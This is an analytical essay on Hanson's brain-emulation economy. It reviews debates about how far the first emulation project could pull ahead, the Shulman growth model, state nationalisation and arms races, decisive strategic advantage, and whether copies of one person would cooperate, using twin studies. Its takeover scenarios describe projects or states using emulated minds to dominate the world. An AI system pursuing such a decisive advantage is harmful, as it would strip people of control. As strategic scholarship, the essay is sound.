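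Caplan also argued that choosing docile people would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan listed them in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*. He judged the book 80% wrong. Hanson counted disagreements on 12 of 19 usable claims (63%) and attributed half of them to Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots. This tested how far two economists agree, so it is hardly evidence about the future.

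In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander worried that employers would go further and alter the copies. They could suppress sexual desire, produce the effects of stimulants without harming a body, and perhaps control the brain's reward system until workers could think of nothing except the task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships help people to be productive, so employers would lose by removing them. That seems right for a manager or an inventor, but less convincing for a copy that exists for one hour to complete one form.

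### How fast could all this happen?

Critics have also challenged the basis of the forecast. Alexander noted that Hanson defends long-range forecasting by citing a list of predictions the engineer John Watkins made in 1900. By Alexander's count, only eight of the 28 were even somewhat correct. Watkins wrongly predicted, for example, that people would eradicate all insects and grow peas as large as beets.

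Caplan's strongest criticism is of Hanson's assumption that the emulation economy would double every month. Hanson bases this partly on the fact that a 3D printer can make about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Caplan answered that zoning rules, scarce materials and regulation would prevent such fast growth, and that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry overcame similar obstacles. Caplan replied that monthly doubling means overcoming them faster and faster.

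Caplan is probably right that a self-copying printer is a poor guide to how quickly a country can build power stations and chip factories. But wages could fall even if the number of copies doubled every year instead of every month. A thousand copies would then become a million in ten years instead of ten months, which could still be enough to take over a profession. The delay would matter more to the first templates, because microscopes that scan one brain a year could add ten competitors in those ten years.

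## How far ahead could the first successful team get?

The power of the first team to build a working emulation would depend on how long it was the only team with one and how much it could do in that time. The fullest argument about this took place on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints it. "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in the abilities of an artificial mind. Hanson expected the first team to become extremely rich without taking over the world. Carl Shulman and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it might well be able to take over.

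### Dozens of projects and one success

Hanson's scenario, set out in a post called "Emulations Go Foom", begins with investors weighing the cost of an attempt against the prize. An emulation that cost more to run than any human's wages, allowing for its speed, would have little commercial value. The exclusive right to make one that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought that an attempt with a 1% chance of success might benefit society even if it cost a trillion dollars. But the investors would receive only a small part of the benefit, and nobody could convince people who controlled that much money that the project was feasible.

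Once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. If the winner could hope to keep $1 trillion, that chance would be worth $10 billion, more than ten times its cost. Most of the groups would fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer, and others would learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

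Hanson doubted that the first successful team would lead its closest rivals by much more than a year, because news of even a very expensive success would attract enormous investment. Rivals that had chosen a different method would have to re-equip, but he could not imagine there being many methods.

This estimate depends more than it may seem to on rivals copying the winner. Suppose 50 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, but the chance that two or more do is only 9%. In about three-quarters of the cases with a winner, then, no other group would have succeeded independently, and rivals would have to find out what the winner had done.

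The winner would then try to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson assumed that the first emulation would include much more biological detail than it needed. Engineers would remove details and check each time that the emulation stayed sane. He expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten quite easily, after which most gains would come from many small improvements.

Some team would start selling emulations once an emulation cost much less than the wages of a profession whose members were available to scan. Selling would increase the risk of leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. Getting regulatory approval and waiting for customers to reorganise their work might take months or years. Different teams might be the first to build an emulation, the first to sell one and the first to reach very low costs.

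He concluded that the leader might make many trillions of dollars, and that the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after it started the Industrial Revolution. He could not see how anyone would get far enough ahead to take over without a powerful cartel or a strong world government. He also expected self-interest to discourage the winners from wanton destruction, as it usually has.

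The assumption that dozens of teams would compete is now the least plausible part of this scenario. Schons's optimistic estimate for a human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, which only governments and the largest companies could afford. With only four or five serious projects, the second-best could easily be several years behind the best.

### How quickly would rivals learn the method?

Hanson based his confidence that innovations would leak on history. Humans gained an enormous lead over other animals, which he thought was mainly because innovations are hard to pass between species. The first farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them.

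Hanson also gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They were years ahead of everyone else, yet they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating the industry. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

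Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces keep them much longer when their staff support the cause. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets better from Nazi Germany. Hanson answered that he had only said human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but it would be equally true if the lead lasted ten years, so it gives little support to a one-year lead.

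In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The gap between the first country and the second ranged from one month, for putting a person into space, to about five years. For the atomic bomb it was 49 months. He noted that the second country often benefited from spying and published information, and that knowing something is possible encourages others to try. But he thought a rival could fall too far behind to make use of the leader's advances.

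The first team's lead would depend heavily on what leaked. A rival that learned the cell models but had no scan would still have to build or buy thousands of microscopes and then spend about a year scanning somebody. If a thief copied the finished emulation, the lead would end almost immediately. A file of two petabytes, one estimate of its size, would take about 19 days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The leader could reduce this risk by keeping every copy on its own computers and selling only the copies' work. As Yudkowsky pointed out, many software companies already keep their source code private and sell a service.

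A lead of a year or more is therefore quite possible. Hanson and Shulman disagreed mostly about what the first team could do with that lead.

### When a team can copy its own engineers

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, posted the same day as Hanson's scenario, Shulman started from the moment when an emulation becomes cheaper than a skilled worker. From then on, the project could copy an emulated engineer who already knew the project instead of hiring a more expensive human. It could also speed up a copy while it learned a new subject, then make many copies of it. The number of computers, rather than the supply of experts, would then limit the research.

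Engelbart's tools, by contrast, made his engineers more productive but could not produce another engineer. Katja Grace gives a similar example in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of her online discussion of Bostrom's book. Google's employees spend only about 0.5% of their working time searching, so making its search engine 10% faster might save them 0.05% of that time. If an emulation company reduced the computing power each emulation needs by 10%, it could run about 11% more researchers on the same computers.

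Shulman described the feedback with three quantities. In symbols, his model is

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the stock of knowledge, which he measured in researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. The hardware base *h* is the amount of computing the project has, which he treated as fixed in the short run. The efficiency *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises with *s*. Multiplying *h* by *e* gives the number of researchers at work, and therefore the researcher-years added to *s* each year.

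What happens next depends on how much each new piece of knowledge raises efficiency. A simple assumption is that efficiency, *e*, is proportional to *s*ᵏ, where *s* is knowledge, so a 1% rise in knowledge raises efficiency by about *k*%. As an illustration, suppose a project has spent 5,000 researcher-years on its emulation and has enough computers to run 5,000 emulated researchers.

If *k* is 1, efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge. Knowledge doubles every 8.3 months, or every 25 days with ten times the hardware. If *k* is 0.5, the first doubling takes 9.9 months and each later one takes about 40% longer than the one before. If *k* is 2, the first doubling takes six months, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and knowledge grows without bound within a year.

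| *k* | First doubling of knowledge | Second doubling | Gain in efficiency after a year | The same with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14 months | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | Unlimited | Unlimited after five weeks |

The table shows how sensitive the result is to *k*. Without extra hardware, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take nearly 2,000 years if *k* were 0.5, seven years if it were 1, and less than a year if it were 2. The largest figures in the table cannot be realistic, because a model of a brain must need some minimum amount of computing, and *k* would have to fall as the engineers approached that minimum.

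Shulman wrote that ten times more hardware could turn steady growth into an immediate explosion. In this version of his model, ten times more hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it does not change whether growth speeds up or slows down. If *k* is 0.5, each doubling still takes longer than the last, however many computers the project has. A large hardware overhang would help the leader most when *k* is 1 or more.

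The dispute depends on the value of *k*, which nobody knows. If *k* is well below 1, a year's lead would give the first team a useful but ordinary advantage, as Hanson expected. If it is 1 or more, even for just the first few months, a team with plenty of computers could be too far ahead to catch by the time a rival produced its first emulation.

*k* may start high and then fall. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought improvement would probably get easier just after the first human emulation, because the work would shift from scanning brains to editing software. Later the easy improvements would run out. Hanson's scenario follows the same pattern, which makes it less reassuring than he intended, because if engineers can easily make an emulation a thousand times cheaper, the first team might get most of that gain while it still had no competitors.

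Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could cut the cost so far without understanding how the brain works. He added that people who understood it that well could also make the emulations more intelligent. If he was right that large savings are hard to find, *k* is lower than Hanson assumed, and Hanson's conclusion is more likely to hold.

The model also leaves out the time experiments take. The writer Kevin Kelly has argued, as Grace notes, that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. This would slow the editing of an emulation less than it would slow chemistry, because the tests run on computers. But each test means running an altered brain long enough to see whether it goes mad, on machines that could be running researchers instead. If tests took up half the hardware, every doubling would take twice as long.

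### Is it better to own emulations than to rent them?

Hanson told Shulman that his argument contained "a basic economic confusion". Someone who can make a product for less than it sells for will earn profits, but those profits don't necessarily help them find the next improvement. Other people also have money to spend on the same research.

Yudkowsky objected that the leader would use emulated researchers to make cheaper emulations, so whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to look up opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose a copy of an engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and rents for $300,000. A rival pays $300,000 to rent one. The owner pays only $50,000 to use one itself but gives up $250,000 in rental profit, so the research costs both of them $300,000.

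Yudkowsky compared the owner to someone buying wholesale while everyone else pays retail, and thought the advantage would keep growing. Hanson replied that if buying from oneself were such an advantage, companies would combine into huge cooperatives to do it. In practice, conglomerates tend to be inefficient and are usually worth more when broken up.

Yudkowsky's comparison with wholesale prices is right while the first team has a monopoly. Hanson's reasoning works in a competitive market, where renting out one more copy barely changes the price. Suppose the team rents out 10,000 engineers at $300,000 each, for $3 billion a year, and to rent out another 1,000 it would have to lower the price of every copy to $280,000. Its revenue would rise to only $3.08 billion, so keeping those 1,000 copies for its own research would cost it $80,000 each in lost revenue, while a rival would have to pay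 about $300,000 to rent one.

The leader might also refuse to rent engineers to its competitors. Shulman argued that a company seeking only profit would want to delay sales and keep improving its emulations, because selling them could end its control of the technology. A monopoly on a much cheaper emulation would be worth far more than a monopoly on the first version.

The economist James Miller, who took part in the debate, raised a different objection to the snowball. Suppose Company A has a cheap emulation and Company B has an expensive one. A dollar spent by A will earn more than a dollar spent by B. But if investors expect B to make a profit in the long run, they will lend it whatever it needs, so A's higher income gives it no financial advantage. Shulman agreed, as long as contracts and property stayed secure. Lenders might doubt that they would if the borrower or its rival could become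 more powerful than the courts.

If A can run a million emulated researchers, B cannot hire a million human ones even with unlimited credit, because no more than about 5,000 people work in emulation and related fields. B's main advantage is that it only has to repeat what A has already done, which usually takes much less research than doing it first.

B could use borrowed money more effectively by buying computers. If hardware limits A's research, every machine B buys slows A down. Bostrom expected this kind of competition to raise the price of computing until running one more copy cost about as much as the copy earned. He added that a project with the only emulation might pay less, since nobody else could yet make such good use of the machines. Even so, investors who believed B was a year from success would have good reason to bid against A for them.

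### Governments and a race between states

Shulman thought Hanson's company would not get to choose when to start selling. Once a government learned somebody had a cheap emulation, it would take over the technology under national security laws and supply a large share of the country's server farms. The project could then run many millions of copies at natural speed. He found it hard to believe that an American or Chinese president who understood the consequences would do anything else, because private emulations could push wages below what humans need to live on, upset the military balance and make humans a small minority. He compared leaving emulations in private hands to letting citizens own nuclear missiles.

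Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are good only for war, whereas emulations would displace competitors by lowering costs, as most new technologies do. He said companies and countries would adopt them for profit. He also told Shulman that his warnings about war sounded like "crazy paranoid rants".

Shulman has the better argument about nationalisation, and it does not depend on anyone expecting a war. A government might take over the project because millions of voters were about to lose their jobs, or because it wanted the tax revenue. It would probably also know about the project in advance, because thousands of microscopes are hard to hide. Shulman suggested that a company might seek computers or money covertly to avoid being taken over, but a project of the size Schons describes would be difficult to keep secret from the beginning.

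Nationalisation would give the lead to a state with far more hardware. In the model, a state that gave the project 100 times as many computers would make every doubling of knowledge 100 times faster, so each would take two and a half days if *k* were 1. Shulman imagined a state that used such a workforce to secure itself against rebellion, did billions of person-years of research, and then extended its control to the rest of the planet. This scenario also requires the copies to stay loyal to the state.

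In his post "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller described how a race between states could begin even if the first emulation were commercially useless. In his scenario, a group with $300 million to spend on computing wants to make history. It rents other people's computers when demand is low, which gives it roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. Its emulation takes about ten seconds to do one second of human thinking, so the experiment produces about four days of thought.

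The group's lead would be worth little in itself, because rivals would have plenty of time to catch up before emulations could compete with human workers. Running the group's emulation at full speed would take about $30 billion of hardware, and in Sandberg's model emulations become competitive at roughly $1 million. If computing prices halved every two years, the cost would take about 30 years to fall that far, or ten if better software also made emulations a thousand times cheaper.

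However, everyone would now know that cheap emulations were coming. Miller suspected that governments would respond by spending trillions of dollars on their own projects. He thought the American and Chinese armed forces might face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Each would take large risks with safety to improve its chance of winning. Miller hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try and the Americans could go slowly, but he doubted it because China was growing fast.

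Hanson answered in *Total Tech Wars* (2008) that people can turn almost any new technology into a war by expecting one. If each side believes the other wants total victory, each has to act as if that were true. He wrote that governments are bad at guessing which technological races they can win and overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of being second. He wanted people to avoid careless talk of total war because it might help cause one.

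In the same post, he still expected a gradual change if computing power was the last technology to arrive. But he conceded that if one group suddenly found the last cell model when computers were already cheap, it "could gain enormous wealth, to use as they saw fit". A group that believed it was at war might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. So Hanson and Shulman disagreed mainly about how likely a late breakthrough in cell models was and how the winners would behave, and less about what could happen after one.

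Yudkowsky agreed that expectations can make a race worse, but only in some circumstances. If a technology improves smoothly enough, nobody can dominate by keeping secrets. If it advances in very large jumps, the team that makes the next jump could dominate even after sharing all its earlier work. Expectations matter between these extremes, where one team would pull ahead if everyone kept secrets but not if everyone shared. So an agreement to share emulation technology would work best if no single discovery were worth too much.

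Miller thought the two sides were partly talking about different periods. Hanson was describing the years after the first emulation, when no group would dominate, and Yudkowsky the time after artificial minds had begun to improve themselves rapidly. Both could be right if the first period lasted long enough. In Miller's scenario that period would last for years, but after a late breakthrough in cell models it might last only weeks.

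### How large would the lead have to be?

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He gives 15 reasons to doubt that a small team with one clever AI could outgrow the rest of the world within months, an idea he compares to the plot of a superhero comic. Several concern the design of AI and hardly apply to emulations, which copy a design that already works. Others do apply, such as his arguments that improvements in software seem to follow improvements in hardware, that society does not vastly underfund research, and that most progress does not come from a few geniuses.

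All three points suggest a low *k*. If better software depends on new hardware, a team with a fixed number of computers would soon run out of improvements, however many researchers it could run. A reader of Muehlhauser's page complained that Hanson's sources support his claims less strongly than he implies, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Bostrom took the possibility of a takeover more seriously. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for complete world domination, and thought whether a project gained one depended mainly on how long the change from human-level to far superhuman intelligence took. If it took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and none would be far enough ahead. He put typical leads at a few months to a few years, so the outcome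 is uncertain when the change takes about as long as the lead.

Grace was not convinced that one project could outgrow the world. She agreed that a successful project would attract people and money, but said many projects do this without rivaling everyone else combined. She thought Bostrom needed figures for how much a project would grow and how large it would have to become.

In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later part of the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. He said a 1,000-fold rise in its productivity would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces, and even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. Another participant objected that a team would not need to match the whole economy if it could control the right part, such as the armies of the northern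 hemisphere. Christiano replied that other people were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

Cheap copying could produce large gains, but probably not that large. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 a year and earns $100,000, as the first emulated lawyers did in the earlier example. A team with $1 billion could run 100,000 copies for a year and earn $10 billion. If it spent all its income on more copies, it would have $10 trillion after four years, a 10,000-fold increase. But it would need 100 million copies in the fourth year, and wages would have fallen steeply long before then. The team might become the richest company in history by the second year, and would then depend on governments letting it keep the money.

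A military lead might matter sooner than an economic one, but the best precedent is unclear. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. One participant in Grace's discussion thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have taken over the world, a small group within it would have found doing so very hard. The comparison suggests that a government with emulations is a greater danger than a company with them.

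A lead could also grow without a sudden explosion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a project might gain a decisive advantage even if progress were gradual. He later added a note saying that he had made a big mistake in his original argument.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a more careful version of the idea. It models two rival economies that use AI able to do all human work, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use it and in hardware. In some simulations, the lead shrinks because the follower copies the leader's technology or the leader cannot invest fast enough. In others, the leader learns to improve the technology by using it, and the profits pay for more hardware, so a small lead grows into an extreme one.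 Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and found both outcomes across wide ranges of assumptions.

The model is about AI in general, but its assumption that software can fully replace human labour is also central to the argument about emulations. In the model, the leader could pull away even if *k* were too low for an explosion, as long as it kept reinvesting. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower could often delay or prevent a lead based on investment, but could do little about one based on AI that rapidly improved itself. Acting early helped the follower far more than acting after the gap had widened.

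A companion article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, warns that equal technology does not guarantee equal economic results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American limits on chip exports. Many people took this as evidence that no lead in AI would last, but a rival can match the leader's technology without catching up economically. With emulation, too, a rival that produced an equally good one a year after the first might find that the leader had already bought or reserved most of the computers the rival needed.

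## Would copies of one person act together?

If the lead project copied one engineer a million times, its power would depend partly on how well the copies got on. Copies with the same aims could strike together, vote together or staff an army that outsiders could not infiltrate, while copies who quarrelled would supply little more than labour. In 1994 Hanson thought that some families of copies "might be very loyal, while others might fight constantly". He added that "one man, one vote" might need changing, since a large family of copies would have an obvious candidate to represent it in a legislature.

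People who argue about this tend to confuse three questions: whether copies start with the same aims, whether they keep them, and whether shared aims make them cooperate. Suppose Anna, the lawyer in the earlier examples, has a daughter. Anna's copies would all want the girl to be safe, and they could work together for that. But each would also want to live with her, which would set them against each other.

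### Why self-sacrificing groups might win

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour copies who unite into superorganisms, groups of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Much of the group's advantage would come from deleting its members freely. The group could save Anna's file when she was rested and interested, since people work best then. For each short task, it would start a copy from that file, delete her when she finished, and give the computer to a fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also test teaching methods or simulated drugs on thousands of copies and keep only the best copies. But a copy who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

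Some people may already have views that would let them accept dying while their copies live on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. But the survey asked only about a person's replacement, whereas a member of a superorganism must also die for copies who split off from her earlier. Shulman answered that a soldier who would die for her country might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on her life. He added that even a selfish person would want her future copies to care about each other. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she does best if neither will cheat the other.

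Competition between groups would then spread this attitude. Suppose a computer for one emulation rents for $10,000 a year, and an ordinary copy earns just enough to pay for it. A group that gets twice as much work from the same machine can pay up to $20,000. As such groups grew, they would bid up the rent until ordinary copies could no longer afford to run. A united clan could also limit its own numbers without help from the courts, keeping its prices high and using the income to pay for more research.

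A country could pass laws to protect ordinary copies, but Shulman expected countries without such laws to outgrow it, just as Hanson expected countries without wage laws to outgrow those with them. Countries without protections might also be better armed and readier to fight. Shulman imagined a power that could destroy its rival by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Inhabitants who cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism would regard the losses as ordinary deletions, because it could make new copies as soon as it had new computers.

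That example understates the war's damage. If the retaliation also destroyed 90% of the country's computers and factories, its economy would have to double more than three times to recover, which would take over three months if it doubled every month and over three years if it doubled every year. Hanson notes in a summary of *The Age of Em* that emulations need not fear death but would still fear a war's destruction.

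Shulman concluded that superorganisms would predominate unless a world government prevented it, and that they would make a world government easier to create. A ruler could fill the army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted person, up to one for every resident. The copies could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons, a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Two hostile states could also check compliance with a treaty using joint teams of copies from both sides, and regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they could not take military secrets home.

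Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that contracts and property rights would provide most of these gains. For example, Anna could agree before she is copied that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop one clan from robbing or enslaving another, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more.

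Hanson is probably right about office work. Whoever controls the computer can delete a copy on schedule even if she has changed her mind, so an employer does not need her devotion. Devotion matters much more if the copies control the weapons or the computers, because there may then be nobody else to enforce the contract.

### Do copies keep the aims they start with?

Two new copies of Anna would be far more alike than identical twins, because they would share her memories and opinions as well as her genes. Segal (2017), in *Twins Reared Together and Apart*, describes the twins Jack and Oskar, who were born in Trinidad in 1933 and separated at six months. Jack grew up there as a Jew and became very pro-British, while Oskar grew up as a Catholic in Nazi Germany and took part in the Hitler Youth. They had similar personalities, but when they met at 20 their politics were so opposed that they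 parted not intending to meet again. Later, each realised that in the other's place he would have held the views he hated. Copies would separate as adults, with their politics already formed, but a century of work in different places might still change them a good deal.

The copies' initial aims would depend on who had been scanned. In the 2008 debate reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson expected profit-seeking projects to choose people who could earn high wages and stay sane as emulations. He thought such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal", and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions. Shulman answered that a chief executive could scan close friends and relatives, and that a state could scan skilled people who were loyal to it. Both could then test the copies' loyalty as thoroughly as they liked.

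To keep the copies' values from changing, Shulman would have the group delete each copy after a short period of work and start a new one from the same saved file. No copy would then run long enough to change her mind. For Anna to learn something lasting, the group would have to save a new file after the lesson, and Shulman would have earlier versions of her test the new one's loyalties first.

These updates are the weak point. A hundred updates, each too small a change for the test to detect, could add up to a large one. At 1,000 times natural speed, workers due for a reset every month of their own time would need one every 43 minutes of real time, so the project would have to leave the resets to other copies.

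Resetting also has a drawback. Hanson pointed out that copies adapt to their jobs, and that there may be no way to merge what they learn into one mind. An Anna who is good on average across all jobs may be worse at each one than a copy who specialised in it. He also argued from history that successful organisations often enforce loyalty within a team or a firm, but achieve much less loyalty across a nation. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that emulations would form somewhat larger organisations than humans do.

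The history is a weaker guide here than Hanson suggests, because no nation has ever consisted of people with the same childhood. His own forecast also supports Shulman's view, because the short-lived copies who do most of the work would hardly have time to form new opinions. But the long-lived managers who direct them could come to disagree, and a split between two managers could divide the whole workforce.

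Hanson thinks clans would try to prevent such splits. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he expects copies who made a plan together before splitting to feel like the same person while carrying it out. Copies who openly disagree would be more likely to see themselves as different people, so clans might discourage open disagreement. But he also expects most copies to feel secure in their clan membership and so put more of their energy into identifying with their job and team. Teammates from different clans might then be more loyal to one another than to their clans.

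A clan could also stay united as its members drift. Yudkowsky worried about emulations of people who had seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". Copies with the same weaknesses and similar working conditions might turn against the lead project at about the same time.

### Two copies and a pay cut

Copies can want the same thing and still compete for it. Suppose two copies of Anna work for one company, which offers each lower pay. If both refuse, each keeps $30,000 a year after paying for her computer. If only one accepts, she gets all the work and earns $50,000, while the other earns nothing. If both accept, each earns $10,000.

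| | Second copy refuses | Second copy accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy refuses** | $30,000 each | First $0, second $50,000 |
| **First copy accepts** | First $50,000, second $0 | $10,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each copy earns more by accepting, whatever the other does. Their shared aim does not help them if it is "I want to earn as much as I can", because "I" means a different person for each copy.

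One solution is for the copies to care about each other. Let *a* be the value one copy places on a dollar for the other, compared with a dollar for herself. If she expects the other to refuse, refusing is worth 30 + 30*a* to her (in thousands of dollars) and accepting is worth 50. The copies could therefore hold out together if each valued the other's dollar at more than about 67 cents, which is a lot to ask of most people but much less than complete selflessness.

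The copies might also cooperate because they think alike. If Anna is sure her copy will decide as she does, they will earn $30,000 each if she refuses and $10,000 each if she accepts, so she should refuse. With these numbers, refusing gives the higher expected income if the chance of a matching decision is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since Anna's choice does not cause her copy's. The reasoning no longer applies once she learns her copy has already refused, because she can then accept and take $50,000. Selfish copies might therefore cooperate best just after copying, before their experiences differ.

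Larger groups have a free-rider problem. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, observes that copies on very low wages could control great wealth as a group, but only if they cooperated, and that uploads may be no better at this than people are today. Suppose a million copies each consider giving $1,000 to a campaign for a law that would be worth $5,000 to every one of them. If each gift raises the chance of success by one in a million, its expected return is half a cent to the giver and $5,000 to the clan as a whole. A copy who valued a dollar for any other copy at more than 20 cents for herself would give, but few people's concern for others grows in proportion to how many others there are.

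Hanson doubts that any of this would transform an economy. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that people already have decent ways to encourage cooperation, such as talking and reputation, and that prisoner's dilemma failures are a tiny part of what goes wrong in a modern economy. This is a good reply to predictions about productivity, but it doesn't address political power. Strikes and coups depend on people trusting each other to take part, and copies who could reliably trust each other would have an advantage that few conspirators have had.

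### What twins do

Nobody can test copies of a person, and identical twins are the nearest substitute. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma game. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and were more likely to keep cooperating. Segal had earlier found the same difference when young twins worked on joint tasks.

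Results from other experiments are less consistent. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) had 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of twins in Singapore, aged seven to nine, play a marble-pulling game. When the twins had to take turns being rewarded, the fraternal pairs competed more, as expected. But when every success rewarded both children, the identical pairs were markedly more competitive, because they fought over which end of the apparatus to use. Loh and Elliott suggest that identical twins may have no settled leader. Copies could have the same trouble, since neither would have an obvious claim to be in charge.

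*Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) describes a larger experiment with 139 identical and 302 fraternal pairs, aged six and a half. The children did a task once for their own benefit and once for their twin's. When they worked for their twin, identical twins did no better than fraternal ones.

Levy and Lo (2022), in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, asked 256 people, using real money, how much they would pay for a relative to receive $50. Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, predicts an amount proportional to the share of genes the two people have in common. The prediction was accurate for most relatives, including ordinary siblings, for whom it is $25. For an identical twin it is the full $50, and people offered more than for any other relative but substantially less than $50. Identical twins are rare, so this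 part of the result probably comes from few people. If copies felt as identical twins do, each would value the other's dollar at between 50 cents and a dollar. They would need to value it at 67 cents or more to hold out in the pay dispute, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they would.

The template's personality may matter as much as the copies' similarity to each other. *The role of dominance in sibling relationships* reports that in a game of chicken, pairs of domineering, highly competitive siblings defected more, while pairs of cooperative siblings took turns and both gained. Mixed pairs fell in between. Two copies are never a mixed pair, so a clan copied from a very competitive person might be among the worst at cooperating. Employers who choose ambitious templates may create such a clan unintentionally.

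Identical twins also seem to be good at coordinating without talking. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, pairs of children aged 7 to 13 answered questions on their own and then again while trying to match their partner. The 53 identical pairs agreed more than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated children who had grown up as siblings. Copies might therefore act together even if an employer cut off communication between them, because each could guess where the others would meet or when they would stop work.

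It is hard to know how far this applies to copies. Twins have usually dealt with each other all their lives and expect to go on doing so, whereas two copies in different offices might never meet. But copies would start out much more alike. In the personality study Segal describes, the correlation between identical twins was only about 0.5, whether they had grown up together or apart. Segal thinks identical twins are drawn together by seeing their own behaviour in each other, and about 80% of those who had grown up apart felt closer to their twin than to a best friend. If she is right, copies might feel closer still. Most of these experiments also involved children playing for small rewards, so they are poor evidence about adults who could lose the computer that keeps them alive.

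### Whose interests would the clan serve?

A united clan would not necessarily work for the lead project. Scanning kills the template, so her interests survive only as the aims her copies inherit, such as the safety of Anna's daughter. Those aims may conflict with an employer's. A company would want its workers to be loyal to it rather than to each other, because a clan that is loyal to itself can strike, and if half the engineers were copies of one person, a strike could close the firm.

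Hanson therefore expects firms and cities to guard against nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. He compares this with how industrial economies weakened the strong family clans of the farming era, whose members favoured relatives and were slow to move to new jobs. If the lead project had only one template, it could not at first protect itself by drawing on several clans.

Hanson wrote in 2008 that cheap emulations might be illegal workers, slaves, tenants who face eviction, or debtors who face repossession, and that his economic conclusions did not much depend on which was most common. But their status matters a great deal for their political power. A copy who owes money on her own computer could have it repossessed if she joined a strike, but a clan that borrowed jointly, as Hanson expects clans to do, could bargain with the lender as a group. Caplan thinks the copies would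 not organise at all, because their owners would choose to copy people who identified with the owners' interests.

Saved files would strengthen whoever held them. If a group of copies objected to their treatment, the holder could delete them and restart from a file made before the objections began, as often as necessary, and the restarted copies would not remember protesting. Shulman proposed resetting as a way for a group to preserve its own values, but it would work equally well for an owner who wanted obedient workers. A clan could protect itself by keeping its own files on its own computers, but the first copies would probably own neither.

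## What deals could share the gains, and would they hold?

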